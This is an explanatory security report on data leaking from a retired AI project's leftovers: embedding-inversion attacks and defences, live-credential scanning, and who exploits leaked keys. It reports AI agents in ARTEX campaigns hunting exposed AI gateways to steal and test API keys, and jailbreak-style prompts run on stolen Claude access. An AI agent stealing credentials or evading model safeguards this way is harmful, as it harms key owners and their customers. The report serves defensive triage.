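| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | 47% |
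| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General prompts, 60–80 characters | 25% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Wikipedia, 60–80 characters | 14% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Short pieces of code, 60–80 characters | 10% |

The lower rates for the newer encoder are poor evidence that it is safer. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds and kept one candidate at a time. When Morris and colleagues kept only one candidate, their rate for ada-002 at 32 tokens was 15%, compared with 61% when they kept more. An attacker who ran more rounds and kept more candidates would probably beat the 2026 figures with modest computing power, since training both models for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs.

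The 47% for health-related prompts needs careful interpretation because these were questions that people might put to a chatbot, not patient records, and many such questions begin with the same few words. Morris and colleagues provide better evidence on medical text. They inverted embeddings of 32-token pieces of clinical notes with invented names inserted, and recovered only 26% of the pieces exactly but 89% of the full names, so text that is recovered inexactly can still leak a person's name.

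Meaningless strings are harder to recover from embeddings, but they are not safe. Seputis and colleagues embedded leaked passwords with ada-002 and recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, using a model not trained for passwords.

### If the attacker doesn't know the encoder

Vec2text needs the encoder that produced the vectors, and a stranger who finds only a list of vectors may not know which one the company used. This often gives little protection, because the number of dimensions narrows the choice and a configuration file or an old script may name the encoder.

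If the search service is still running, its results can reveal the encoder too. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, sent queries to a search system and recorded only which documents it returned, not their order or scores. They ran the same queries through each candidate encoder and eliminated those that returned a different set. They assumed that the attacker has the same documents and that the true encoder is among the candidates, so the method suits a service built on public documents better than a private store of letters.

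Several newer methods require less from the attacker but still depend on the encoder. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs neither leaked examples nor advance training, but it still queries the victim's encoder. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs a text from its vector without running each guess through the encoder again, though its model presumably had to learn from that encoder's vectors beforehand. If so, a provider that switches off its encoder does not stop someone who has already trained such a model.

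*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest case of inversion without the encoder. Its method, vec2vec, relies on the observation that different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. These patterns can be lined up, much as someone can match two maps of one city by the shape of the streets even when the maps differ in scale and orientation.

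The attacker uses their own encoder to compute a second set of vectors from entirely different texts, then trains a neural network to translate the stolen vectors into that encoder's vector space. Another network, trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, must be unable to tell them apart. Translating a vector there and back must return the original, and vectors that were close together must stay close. The attacker doesn't need any text whose vector is known in both spaces. Once the translation works, they can apply inversion methods for their own encoder to the translated vectors.

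Jha and colleagues tested this on 50 Enron emails and a set of tweets. With the best pairs of encoders, the recovered text revealed information from 80% of the emails and 67% of the tweets. A language model judged whether the text revealed anything, and the standard was low. From an email to someone named John about a day's trades, the method produced "John G" and a phrase about future transactions. This gives away a name and a subject, but it is far from a copy of the email.

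Results also depend heavily on the encoders and the number of vectors. On medical records, the true counterpart was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 1% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoders. For one pair of encoders on ordinary text, this rate was 1% with 10,000 stolen vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. A small store from an unknown encoder is therefore much safer than a large one, at least against this method. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) has since replaced the neural network with simpler linear transformations and still needs no matching pairs.

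### Long texts, noise and rounding

Text length is the best protection so far, because a vector has a fixed number of values and a longer text has to share them. Exact recovery from ada-002 fell from 61% at 32 tokens to 8% at about 81. But Morris and colleagues still recovered most of the words at 81 tokens, even when they got the text as a whole wrong, with a word-overlap score of 84 out of 100. For news articles cut to 128 tokens, their score was 52, and Seputis and colleagues got only 36 when they repeated that test. Neither study tested longer texts, though companies often embed passages of several hundred tokens.

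Seputis and colleagues also found that an inversion model works best on texts of the length it was trained for. The model trained on 128-token texts recovered only 5% of 32-token texts. An attacker can train a second model, so this limitation delays an attack more than it prevents one.

Another defence is to add a little random noise to every vector before storing it. In Morris and colleagues' test, a small amount reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its former value, but ten times as much made search useless.

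An attacker who expects noise can reconstruct text better. According to *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), vec2text fails here because the encoder also adds noise to the embeddings of the attacker's guesses. The difference between two noisy vectors has twice the noise variance of one, so the corrector responds largely to noise. The paper's method first trains a separate network to clean the vectors, using only noisy examples, and this raised the reconstruction score by about 154% over vec2text on the same noisy vectors. If that gain applied to the earlier test, the score would rise from 13% of the noise-free value to about a third. The two studies used different set-ups, so this is only a rough indication that noise still protects the text, but much less than the first test suggested.

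Rounding each number to eight bits is simpler. On one collection of arguments, Seputis and colleagues found that rounding lowered the reconstruction score from 59 to 19 with no loss of search quality. On short questions from Quora, the score fell only from 36 to 27. They used inversion models trained on unrounded vectors, so a model trained on rounded ones might recover more. Some databases also keep the full-precision vectors next to the rounded ones, which undoes the protection.

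Both defences work only if the team applied them before anyone copied the vectors, and few teams will have done so in a database they later forgot. Other formats are not obviously safer. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) extends the question to search systems for page images, such as scanned receipts, which store many vectors for each page.

### A triage table

The table sorts leftover artifacts by what they give away. How soon to deal with each one also depends on who can reach it and how easily.

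| Leftover | What its holder can learn or do | What else they need | Treat it like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset or request log | Read customers' words | Nothing | The letters |
| Training log | Read settings and any sample texts | Nothing | The letters, unless a check finds no samples |
| Full checkpoint | Run the model, extract some training text, test for membership, prepare attacks on a successor | Configuration and tokenizer, usually in the same folder | The letters |
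| Adapter | The same as for a full checkpoint | The base model, often public | A full checkpoint |
| Optimizer state | Continue the training | The matching weights | The checkpoint it belongs to |
| Configuration | Identify the base model, encoder and storage locations | Nothing | Internal documents |
| Container image | Use whatever the team packed into it | Nothing | Its most sensitive file |
| Embeddings stored with their text | Read the text | Nothing | The letters |
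| Embeddings alone, encoder known | Recover many short texts, and words and names from longer ones | Use of the encoder | The letters |
| Embeddings alone, encoder unknown | Learn topics and some names | Tens of thousands of vectors and another encoder | The letters, if the store is large |

A checkpoint trained only on public text ranks lower, as does a store of embedded product descriptions. A file in the table is more sensitive than the data that went into it only if it contains a key or helps someone attack a newer model.

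### One million vectors

Suppose the furniture company's old vector database holds one million vectors from text-embedding-3-small. Each vector has 1,536 four-byte numbers, so together they take up about 6.1 gigabytes (1,000,000 × 1,536 × 4 bytes). A stranger with an ordinary 100-megabit connection could copy them in about eight minutes.

The team should first open a few entries to check whether they contain the original text as well as the vectors. Databases used to look up past cases often store both, because the model that drafts the reply takes text as input. If the text is there, anyone who copied the database can read the letters without inverting the vectors.

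Suppose instead that the database holds only vectors. The company had split its letters into 100,000 single sentences of 60 to 80 characters and 900,000 paragraphs of about 200 tokens. The vectors have 1,536 dimensions, which fits both ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small, so a stranger would try those two encoders first.

Elaasar and Lopes' rates for Wikipedia and general prompts suggest that the stranger could recover between 14,000 and 25,000 of the short pieces exactly. The true number could fall outside that range because customers' letters are a different kind of text. Five rounds for every short piece would take up to 500,000 queries to the encoder, which would have cost about a dollar in total at 2023 prices. The stranger could also tell which recoveries were right by checking for a similarity of 1.

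The 900,000 paragraphs are longer than anything in the tests above, and inverting them would probably reveal the subject of most, some phrases and occasionally a name. Inversion would recover order numbers and street addresses less reliably, judging by the results for passwords. The stranger could avoid inverting every paragraph by embedding a sentence about a bereavement or an unpaid debt, finding the vectors closest to it, and inverting only those.

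Even if the stranger somehow failed to identify the encoder, a million vectors would be twenty times as many as vec2vec needed to work well. So the team should change the contents line in the inventory from "old vectors" to "customer letters, four years", and protect the database as it protects the letters.

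## Searching artifacts for credentials that still work

An old file can contain a key to a system that the inventory doesn't list, so the furniture company can't judge its forty items by their contents alone. The team has to search every item for keys and find out which keys still work.

### How keys get into artifacts

Many keys are uploaded in code, when an engineer types a key into a script to get it running quickly and then uploads the script with the model. On Hugging Face, models, datasets and demo apps are all stored in repositories managed with Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code. Developers leak many secrets in Git repositories, according to Truffle Security's *TruffleHog partners with Hugging Face to scan for secrets*.

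Git also keeps every version of a file that someone has committed, or saved, so anyone with the history can still read a key that an engineer has deleted from the newest version of a script. A normal download leaves out some of these old versions. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Aqua Security finds significant exposure of enterprise secrets* reports that most scanners search only the normal download and so miss almost 18% of secrets. In November 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz reviewed 50 leading AI companies, searching deleted forks as well, and found that 65% of the companies had leaked secrets that still worked.

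Even if a notebook reads a key from a safe place, a line that prints the settings saves the key in the notebook file with the other results.

A key deleted while building a container image can remain in the image's layers. Each build step adds a layer, and a later layer can mask a file from an earlier one but can't remove it. If one step copies in a settings file containing a key and the next deletes it, the running program can't see the file, but anyone who downloads the image can open the earlier layer and read it. Images built on top of that image also inherit the key. In *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI apps by Tsinghua University and the security company QI-ANXIN, Gu, Pu and colleagues found an official app on the model-hosting site Replicate whose image contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account. The same token was in the images of 76 other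 apps.

Programs also write keys to their *runtime logs*, the records of what they do while running. A developer may print a key while debugging a failed request and forget to remove that line of code. Many web servers log the URL of every request, and some services put access tokens in those URLs.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on a developer's machine, can also expose credentials. When Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the developer can tell it not to ask again. Claude Code then saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Git normally skips this file, but the instruction to skip it may be missing if someone copies the project to another computer. IT之家's *官方正在修复：Claude Code被爆把密码写进项目文件，GitHub上发现2539个真实凭据* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found over 100,000 of these files in public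 repositories, about 1,100 of which contained secrets. Apiiro counted 2,539 real credentials in 1,994 repositories when it included commit histories, shared settings and the agents' chat logs. One in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 under 500 bytes, probably because the file grows each time a developer approves another command.

Keys end up in datasets because people usually assemble datasets automatically from code, web pages and conversations that nobody reads first. Images can contain keys too. *Hugging Face security analysis*, by it4sec, describes image files with keys in their metadata. ComfyUI, an image-generation tool that can save its whole workflow inside each image, put them there.

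### How a scanner recognises a key

A scanner first looks for known patterns. For example, an email service might start every key with the same four characters, followed by 32 letters and digits. Ordinary text almost never has that form, so a scanner can search millions of files for it with few false matches.

Passwords have no fixed form because people choose them. In *Automated Detection of Password Leakage from Public GitHub Repositories*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2023) observed that existing tools focused on secrets with distinctive formats. They trained neural networks to recognise passwords from the surrounding code and detected 142,479 in 64,045 repositories.

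For keys with no known pattern, many scanners measure randomness. The usual measure is *Shannon entropy*, which gives the average number of bits of information per character:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character *i*. In "password", the letter *s* appears twice among eight characters and contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The other six letters appear once each and contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits apiece, so the total is 2.75 bits. A string of eight different characters scores 3 bits, the maximum for that length, and the difference is too small to separate a word from a random key.

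Longer strings are easier to tell apart. The phrase "the customer returned a red sofa" has 32 characters and scores about 3.6. A random string of 32 letters and digits usually scores about 4.5, so a scanner that flags strings above 4 would catch a key like this but not the phrase. It would also flag plenty of harmless strings that are common in machine-learning projects, such as program-generated file names and pieces of encoded images.

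Neither method shows whether a key still works. The scanner can check by sending a harmless request to the service that issued the key, such as one that looks up the key's account. If the request succeeds, the key still works. TruffleHog, from Truffle Security, and Kingfisher, a free scanner from MongoDB, both do this for many services.

A rejected key may still work from inside the company's network, or it may open one database but lack permission for the request the scanner sent. A service may also accept an invalid key. The furniture company's old vector database answers without a login, so it would probably accept a made-up key. The team should try a deliberately wrong key first.

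The team should test only the company's own keys, because using a stranger's key may be illegal even if the request is harmless. It should send each key only to its issuer, never to a website that offers to check it. The scanner's report lists working keys, so the team shouldn't leave it in a storage bucket where it could be forgotten.

### Six hundred matches at the furniture company

In an invented example, the scanner finds 600 matches in the forty items. Of these, 485 only look like keys, 95 are real keys that no longer work, and 20 are working keys.

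Without a live check, someone has to read all 600 matches, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each, and 97% of them are not working keys. Even then, the reader can't tell the 20 working keys from the 95 revoked ones, because they look the same.

When the scanner checks with the issuers, they accept 12 keys and reject 95. The scanner can't test the other 493 because it can't identify an issuer or can't reach the system. Eight of these are working passwords for databases that only machines inside the company can reach. If the team looks only at the 12 accepted keys, it will miss these eight.

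The team therefore also reads the 40 untested matches that appear near the word "password" or the name of a company server. These include seven of the eight passwords.

| | Read everything | Read accepted keys only | Read accepted keys and 40 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches to read | 600 | 12 | 52 |
| Working keys among them | 20 | 12 | 19 |
| False alarms | 580 | 0 | 33 |
| Time at five minutes each | 50 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours 20 minutes |

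The middle column misses 40% of the working keys. A loss of this size seems realistic, given a finding from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding secrets. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that teams miss 46% of critical secrets when they sort secrets only by whether they pass a live check. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in this result, but the reason behind it is sound, since outside checks often can't reach the most sensitive systems.

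### How often a leaked key still works

The largest test so far used a snapshot of public code assembled to train AI models. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million GitHub repositories as they stood on 7 August 2025. The company tested the credentials it found in late July 2026, and 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for at least 784 days, and the oldest, a database login, dated from June 2009.

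The share of leaked keys that still worked depended almost entirely on the type of key, according to figures in Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026) and OpenNET's *В GitHub выявлено 543 тысячи оставленных в репозиториях действующих токенов* (2026).

| Type of credential | Found | Still working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm token (publishes JavaScript packages) | 101,886 | 1 | 0.001% |
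| Hugging Face token | 30,437 | 15 | 0.05% |
| GitHub token | 73,048 | 260 | 0.4% |
| Docker Hub token (container images) | 3,790 | 1,244 | 33% |
| SendGrid key (sends email) | 22,800 | 9,189 | 40% |
| Google Cloud service account | 126,963 | 69,041 | 54% |
| MySQL database login | 2,421 | 1,806 | 75% |
| PostgreSQL database login | 12,985 | 11,465 | 88% |

Truffle Security attributes much of the difference to automatic revocation. GitHub and npm can cancel their own tokens when they spot them in public code, so most of the matches in those rows that no longer work were probably real keys once. A database usually has no central issuer to cancel its password.

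The 88% for PostgreSQL may overstate the rate for all such logins. Many tutorials and sample projects contain a login for a database on the developer's own machine, and 224 million repositories must hold far more than 12,985 of those, so the scan probably left out logins it couldn't test from outside. For the same reason, these rates don't transfer to databases inside a company's network.

Exposure of Hugging Face tokens seems to have fallen since 2023, when the security company Lasso found more than 1,500 exposed tokens on GitHub and Hugging Face, some of which could be used to change well-known models. The newer study found only 15 tokens in its GitHub snapshot that still worked. Part of the drop may come from the newer study's design, because its methods differ from Lasso's and tokens had almost a year to expire between the snapshot and the test.

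Since February 2024, GitHub has also blocked, by default, any upload that would put a recognised key in a public repository. The rate of recognised keys reaching public code fell by about 53% in the 12 months around that change. But 51.8% of the keys that still worked were types that GitHub doesn't block by default. OpenNET explains that GitHub excludes database logins and private keys to avoid false alarms, and Google's API keys because they begin with the same characters as the Google Maps keys that belong on public web pages. A company that relies on the block alone would therefore miss the types of key most likely to keep working.

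### Other code hosts

Public repositories outside GitHub also contain working credentials. In October 2026 the independent researcher Ben Zimmermann published a scan of 7.25 million public repositories on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting service. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) reports that Zimmermann ran TruffleHog and Kingfisher over the full commit history of every repository and kept only the credentials that worked. The largest group was 9,473 key pairs for Alibaba's cloud. Many keys were for AI services, including 3,170 for DeepSeek, 1,489 for Zhipu's BigModel platform and 1,348 for OpenAI.

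Developers committed 12,242 of the 26,400 credentials in 2025 and some of the others in the late 2000s. Zimmermann sent lists to the companies with the most exposed keys but, when the results came out, had not confirmed that any of them had revoked a key.

*Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets* (Marshall) and *Scanning 2.6 million public Bitbucket Cloud repositories for secrets* (Marshall, 2025) did the same for two other hosts.

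| Host | Repositories | Working credentials | Per million repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitee | 7.25 million | 26,400 | about 3,600 |
| GitLab | 5.6 million | over 17,000 | about 3,000 |
| GitHub | 224.6 million | 543,699 | about 2,400 |
| Bitbucket | 2.6 million | over 6,000 | about 2,300 |

GitHub's rate looks lower than Gitee's partly because the GitHub snapshot contains only the latest version of each repository's main branch. The scan therefore missed every key that a developer had deleted from the code but not revoked. GitHub's true rate is higher, but the snapshot doesn't show by how much.

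Counts are far larger when they aren't limited to secrets confirmed to work. Salivio (2026), in *AI surge drives record secrets sprawl across GitHub*, reports that GitGuardian counted about 29 million hard-coded secrets on public GitHub in 2025. That is over fifty times Truffle Security's total, even though it covers only one year. Most of the difference is presumably dead keys and keys that outsiders can't test.

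### 221,303 working keys in Hugging Face datasets

Truffle Security's scan of Hugging Face covered material closer to the leftovers of an AI project. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of all 187 million files in the site's public datasets. The search found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. The page is dated 1 June 2026, but it mentions news about OpenAI and Hugging Face that probably refers to the break-in described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which dates from July, so Truffle Security seems to have revised the page later.

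The team checked what some of the keys opened.

| What the credentials open | Working credentials | What their holder could reach or do |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 8,594 | 3.5 terabytes of data |
| Google Cloud | 8,557 | 3,811 projects |
| Slack and Mailgun | 5,885 | Chat workspaces and companies' email senders |
| Amazon's cloud (AWS) | 3,343 | At least 185 terabytes in buckets |
| GitHub | 349 | Change code, with 223 of them |
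| Docker Hub | 318 | Upload container images |
| Hugging Face | 237 | Change models or datasets |

Buckets also hold public images and routine logs, so the storage counted was not necessarily all private. The team checked the settings of the largest accounts and confirmed that 51.7 terabytes were in buckets set to block public access. The owners evidently meant that data to be private, and an outside test without a login would have found nothing wrong.

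Truffle Security confirmed that each key worked and looked only at metadata, such as the size of a database or bucket. It did not read database rows, list the files in buckets, download anything or make changes. It also withheld the names of the people and companies involved. These limits protected the owners, but as a result the study measured how much data the keys gave access to much better than how sensitive that data was.

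One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data. Ayrey estimates that the data covers about 3.7% of the world's population, or some 300 million people.

A key can also reach a dataset without anyone publishing code. Someone pasted Python code containing a Brazilian lending company's AWS key into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public research collection of a million chatbot conversations. Other people had copied the collection, so the key, which still worked, appeared in about 18 mirrors. Removing it from the original dataset would not have removed it from the mirrors, and the key's owner may not have known that the collection existed.

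Hugging Face announced that it had built the secret scanner TruffleHog into its platform, and its chief technology officer has since helped Truffle Security extend the scanner to storage buckets. Yet the datasets contained at least 237 working Hugging Face tokens, compared with 15 in the whole GitHub snapshot. This may be because automatic revocation catches tokens in public code better than tokens in a large data file.

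Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* describes a separate Truffle Security study, which collected 64,024 different AWS key pairs from repositories, datasets, container images, software packages and build logs that surfaced between August 2022 and August 2026. Of these, 10,616 were complete enough to test, and 88% of those still worked. Hugging Face was the largest source, where 3,394 datasets contained 8,482 working keys. That is more than twice the 3,343 in the first study, possibly because the company later scanned more of the site.

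The AWS study also offers the best evidence that many of these exposed keys are stale. Among keys whose creation date the team could see, the median age was about five years. Among account holders whose other keys it could see, 86% had no newer key, so there was no sign that anyone had started to replace the leaked one. However, the study can't rule out that some of the old keys are still in daily use.

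### Readable logs in 972,546 AI apps

Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public demo apps from Hugging Face, Replicate and the Chinese site ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. They downloaded each app's source code and container image where they could, then ran their analysis program, Insightor, on the collection.

An ordinary scan for key patterns found 3,418 different tokens hardcoded or stored in images across 4,846 apps. Most were in the source code of Hugging Face apps. The researchers did not use exposed credentials on live systems, so this count of likely keys can't be compared directly with Truffle Security's counts of working ones.

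More surprisingly, developers could expose their keys even when they followed the platforms' advice to keep keys out of code and enter them on a settings page. The platform passes each key to the app when it starts, so a scan of the code finds nothing. But if the app prints the key, it ends up in the runtime log. Hugging Face's website shows the button for viewing a public app's log only to the developer, but the researchers found that the logs were *world-readable*, meaning that any user of the site could obtain them.

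Insightor looks for such leaks by following each key from the line that fetches it from the settings and checking whether it reaches a line that writes to the log. It flagged 936 of the 132,853 Hugging Face apps that used the settings page for secrets.

The researchers checked 500 of the flagged apps by hand and confirmed a leak in 94, or 18.8%. Many of the others printed only the first few characters of the key, or printed it only when a request failed. If the rate holds for all 936 flagged apps, about 176 leaked a key this way. The researchers also found two more leaks among 100 high-risk apps that the program had not flagged.

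These figures are small compared with the number of apps, but the method shows something that a pattern scan can't. A team that has moved all its keys to the settings page still needs to read its logs, including those of old demo apps.

Replicate's logs were readable too, but only to someone who knew a random 26-character identifier, and the researchers confirmed no leaked keys there. ModelScope showed logs only to administrators. Hugging Face masked its own tokens in logs but not those of other services. The study also found flaws in the validity of access tokens and in the web addresses of apps. By the time of publication, Hugging Face had fixed several of the study's findings, but not the readable logs.

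Visitors' keys can leak in the same way. Some apps ask visitors to enter their own OpenAI keys so that they pay for their own requests. The study found 138 apps that logged credentials of this kind. The developer's inventory wouldn't list these keys, because they belong to other people.

### Keys in agent skills

*Agent skills* are packages of written instructions and code that give an AI agent a new ability, such as collecting data from websites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace. Their results show how quickly a list of suspects shrinks when researchers examine each one:

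- A search for words and patterns linked to credentials flagged 8,679 skills.
- An analysis of the instructions and code cut these to 3,156.
- Tests in an isolated environment left 1,427 that behaved suspiciously.
- Three reviewers confirmed 520, of which 437 were careless and 83 malicious.

Only 6% of the skills flagged by the first search were confirmed cases. Most of the 907 that the reviewers rejected at the last step were sending a key to their stated service, which a program can't easily distinguish from theft.

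Debugging messages caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. In an ordinary program, a printed key appears on the developer's own screen, but an agent system feeds the printed text back to the language model. Someone who can write to the agent may then be able to get the key by asking for it.

The reviewers found hard-coded credentials in 107 skills. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI assistance in their commit messages, but the study doesn't compare this with the share among skills without leaks, so it doesn't establish that AI assistance caused the leaks. Credentials remained in more than 50 forks after developers removed them from the original repositories.

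The researchers tested the skills with made-up keys and watched where the keys went, which showed which skills would leak a key. They did not report checking with issuers how many of the hard-coded keys still worked.

### Are most working keys trivial?

These counts may overstate the danger, because many people publish practice projects, and leaking a working key to an empty test database harms nobody.

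Truffle Security's data support this for the typical database. Many of the exposed databases have names that suggest tutorials or to-do lists, and the median MongoDB cluster held 2.8 megabytes. There were 8,594 working database logins, but only 94 of the databases held more than a gigabyte.

The largest database held 617.7 gigabytes, about 220,000 times the median and over a sixth of all the database storage the team measured. Sizes vary so much that the median is almost no use for estimating the total harm. The logins also included one for a server linked to an American defence contractor and a set linked to a Brazilian federal agency.

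Size is a poor guide to sensitivity. At about a thousand characters per letter, 2.8 megabytes can hold 2,800 customer letters, while 600 gigabytes could be old machine logs. A GitHub token stores no data, but one in the datasets belonged to the founder of a widely used registry of MCP servers, the tool servers that AI agents call. Someone with that token could have changed software that many people run. In the AWS study, 18% of the working keys from Hugging Face had root privileges, which give full control of the account.

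Most of the 221,303 credentials probably open little of value, though the groups in the table above cover only about an eighth of them. But you can't tell which ones are trivial from a key's format or the file it came from. Truffle Security could look only at sizes and permissions because the systems belonged to strangers, but the furniture company can log in to its own systems and check what they contain. For example, one of its 19 keys might open a three-megabyte database called "test" that an engineer filled with real customers' addresses because made-up ones kept failing the form's checks.

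## Deciding what to fix first, given who collects leftovers

The furniture company's team now has a list of forty items, eight of which anyone can open, and 19 keys that it knows still work. It can't deal with everything in one afternoon, and a sensible order depends on who looks for such leftovers, how quickly they find them and what they do next. Some of the evidence comes from attacks on real victims. Much of the rest comes from *decoys*, which are fake servers and harmless keys that researchers leave in the open and watch. Decoys are useful for measuring how quickly attackers act, but they give little evidence of damage because they hold nothing real to steal.

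### How a stolen key becomes a paid service

Free use of AI models is the motive with the best evidence. *LLMjacking* means running large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, on somebody else's account. As a business it works roughly like this:

1. A program collects keys from public code, open servers or infected computers.
2. It sends a small request with each key to see whether the key works and which models it opens.
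3. The operator puts the working keys in a pool behind a gateway, which forwards each customer's request using one of them. If a key stops working, the gateway can switch to another.
4. Customers pay the operator less than the AI company charges, and the AI company bills the owner of the key.

The cloud-security company Sysdig describes an observed campaign of this kind, Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Its operators used internet-scanning services to find unprotected AI servers, checked how good the access was, and resold it. Sysdig says it was the first LLMjacking operation with a clear marketplace that researchers could trace to its sellers.

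A leaked key can do serious financial damage even if it would sell for very little. Stolen accounts sell for as little as $30, according to the security company Rescana. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports a case from Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, in which unauthorised use cost one victim nearly $1 million before the victim contained it.

Whatever the customers ask for is also recorded under the owner's account. In a 2024 campaign that the security company Permiso observed and Wiz summarises, attackers used AWS keys, mostly from GitHub, to run role-play chatbots on Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts meant to get around the models' safety filters. Another group, Storm-2139, stole Microsoft customers' keys and used them to make explicit images and deepfakes for profit. Microsoft's lawsuit against the group became public in January 2025, and Cabra reports in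 *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the company dismantled the operation. The wider trade survived, since Sysdig described an organised marketplace a year later.

The owner of an open server that runs its own models, such as an Ollama server, gets no bill from an AI company. The owner pays for the electricity or the rented machine, and that cost may not change when strangers start using the server, which makes the abuse harder to notice.

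### Data thieves, supply-chain attackers and researchers

There is plenty of evidence that attackers steal data, but less that they look for forgotten AI files in particular. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes observed attacks using ARTEX, a free program whose AI agents carry out break-ins from goals written in ordinary language. In one campaign, attackers stole about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX's developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew the code in October 2026, but others had already copied it.

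A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. The same FBI alert describes a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which opened the way to more than 2,250 downstream customers. Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, has linked recent compromises of popular JavaScript libraries to a North Korean group. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group, tried to use ARTEX to reach other companies through their software suppliers.

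All of these attacks have been observed, but on ordinary software. The nearest equivalent in a retired AI project is a token that lets someone replace a public model's files. Security researchers, including Lasso in 2023, have found such tokens publicly exposed. This shows that the opportunity exists, but not that criminals have used it.

Malware also steals keys from people's own computers. In August 2026, someone used Telegram to release data stolen from 5,871 infected machines. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found thousands of unexpired login sessions for technology and AI companies and dozens of working plain-text keys in that data. A former engineer's laptop can therefore leak the company's key even if the key was never in a repository.

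Some collectors mean no harm. When a writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that monitors attacks, posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub, people tried them within minutes, but nearly all the attempts came from one company. Intentions are often hard to judge from outside. Zenity Labs, the research team of an AI-security company, examined two scanning campaigns recorded by the monitoring company GreyNoise between October 2025 and January 2026, and could say only that one was more probably the work of attackers. An owner who sees a stranger's test request in a log faces the same uncertainty and has to replace the key either way.

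### AI agents that hunt for keys

Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot. Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, MadPot captured requests from AI agents that included their working memory from attackers' ARTEX campaigns. The decoys could capture these requests because the attackers avoided paying for their own language model. Zenity Labs explains that attackers can set an agent to use somebody's exposed AI server as its language model. Every request to that server then has to contain the agent's instructions and descriptions of its tools. Some of the servers that the ARTEX agents used were Amazon's decoys.

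Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) details Amazon's findings, including a campaign in which AI agents searched for exposed gateways, such as LiteLLM and One API, that hold keys for several AI companies. The agents also targeted chat pages and app-building tools, including Open WebUI and Dify. They extracted the keys, tested them, and used the pooled working keys to cover the cost of the models they ran on.

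Most of the entry points were ordinary weaknesses, such as unfinished installations, management pages without a login and default passwords. The agents found their targets through scanning services, code sites, software packages, container images and paste sites (public pages for sharing text).

The agents graded a find as level 1 if it was a lead, level 2 if it was a key that had made a successful request, and level 3 if it gave them a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, presumably because the owner might have revoked them or other thieves might have used them up.

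An old key can still be at risk. Many of the working credentials in Truffle Security's GitHub scan had been public for years, and testing one takes almost no effort. Other collectors also may not follow the 30-day rule.

Amazon's evidence is unusual because it comes from real campaigns observed through decoy sensors. The records mention hundreds of targets, but they are mostly the agents' own notes, and an agent can record a success it didn't have. They are therefore more reliable evidence of the method than of the number of victims.

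Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, describes an AWS study of 3 December in which a probable AI agent connected to a decoy MCP server and asked for its list of tools. The agent read the descriptions and 348 milliseconds later chose the right tool for stealing the server's fake cloud keys. Within ten seconds it was testing the keys. It then explored storage and requested a key for Amazon's AI service. The attack took 94 operations over 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

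AWS is moderately confident that the attacker was an autonomous agent. An ordinary script could have been as fast, but it couldn't have handled tools it wasn't written for. The attack is evidence of ability and intent, but it had no victim because it succeeded only against a decoy.

The same study found that the median time before someone tried to exploit a new AI decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Sugue (2026), in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*, reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million. Antipov dates the later figure to the third quarter and reports an increase of only about 80% for the other technologies that AWS watches. Automated attempts take little effort, so the ninefold rise need not mean nine times as many attackers.

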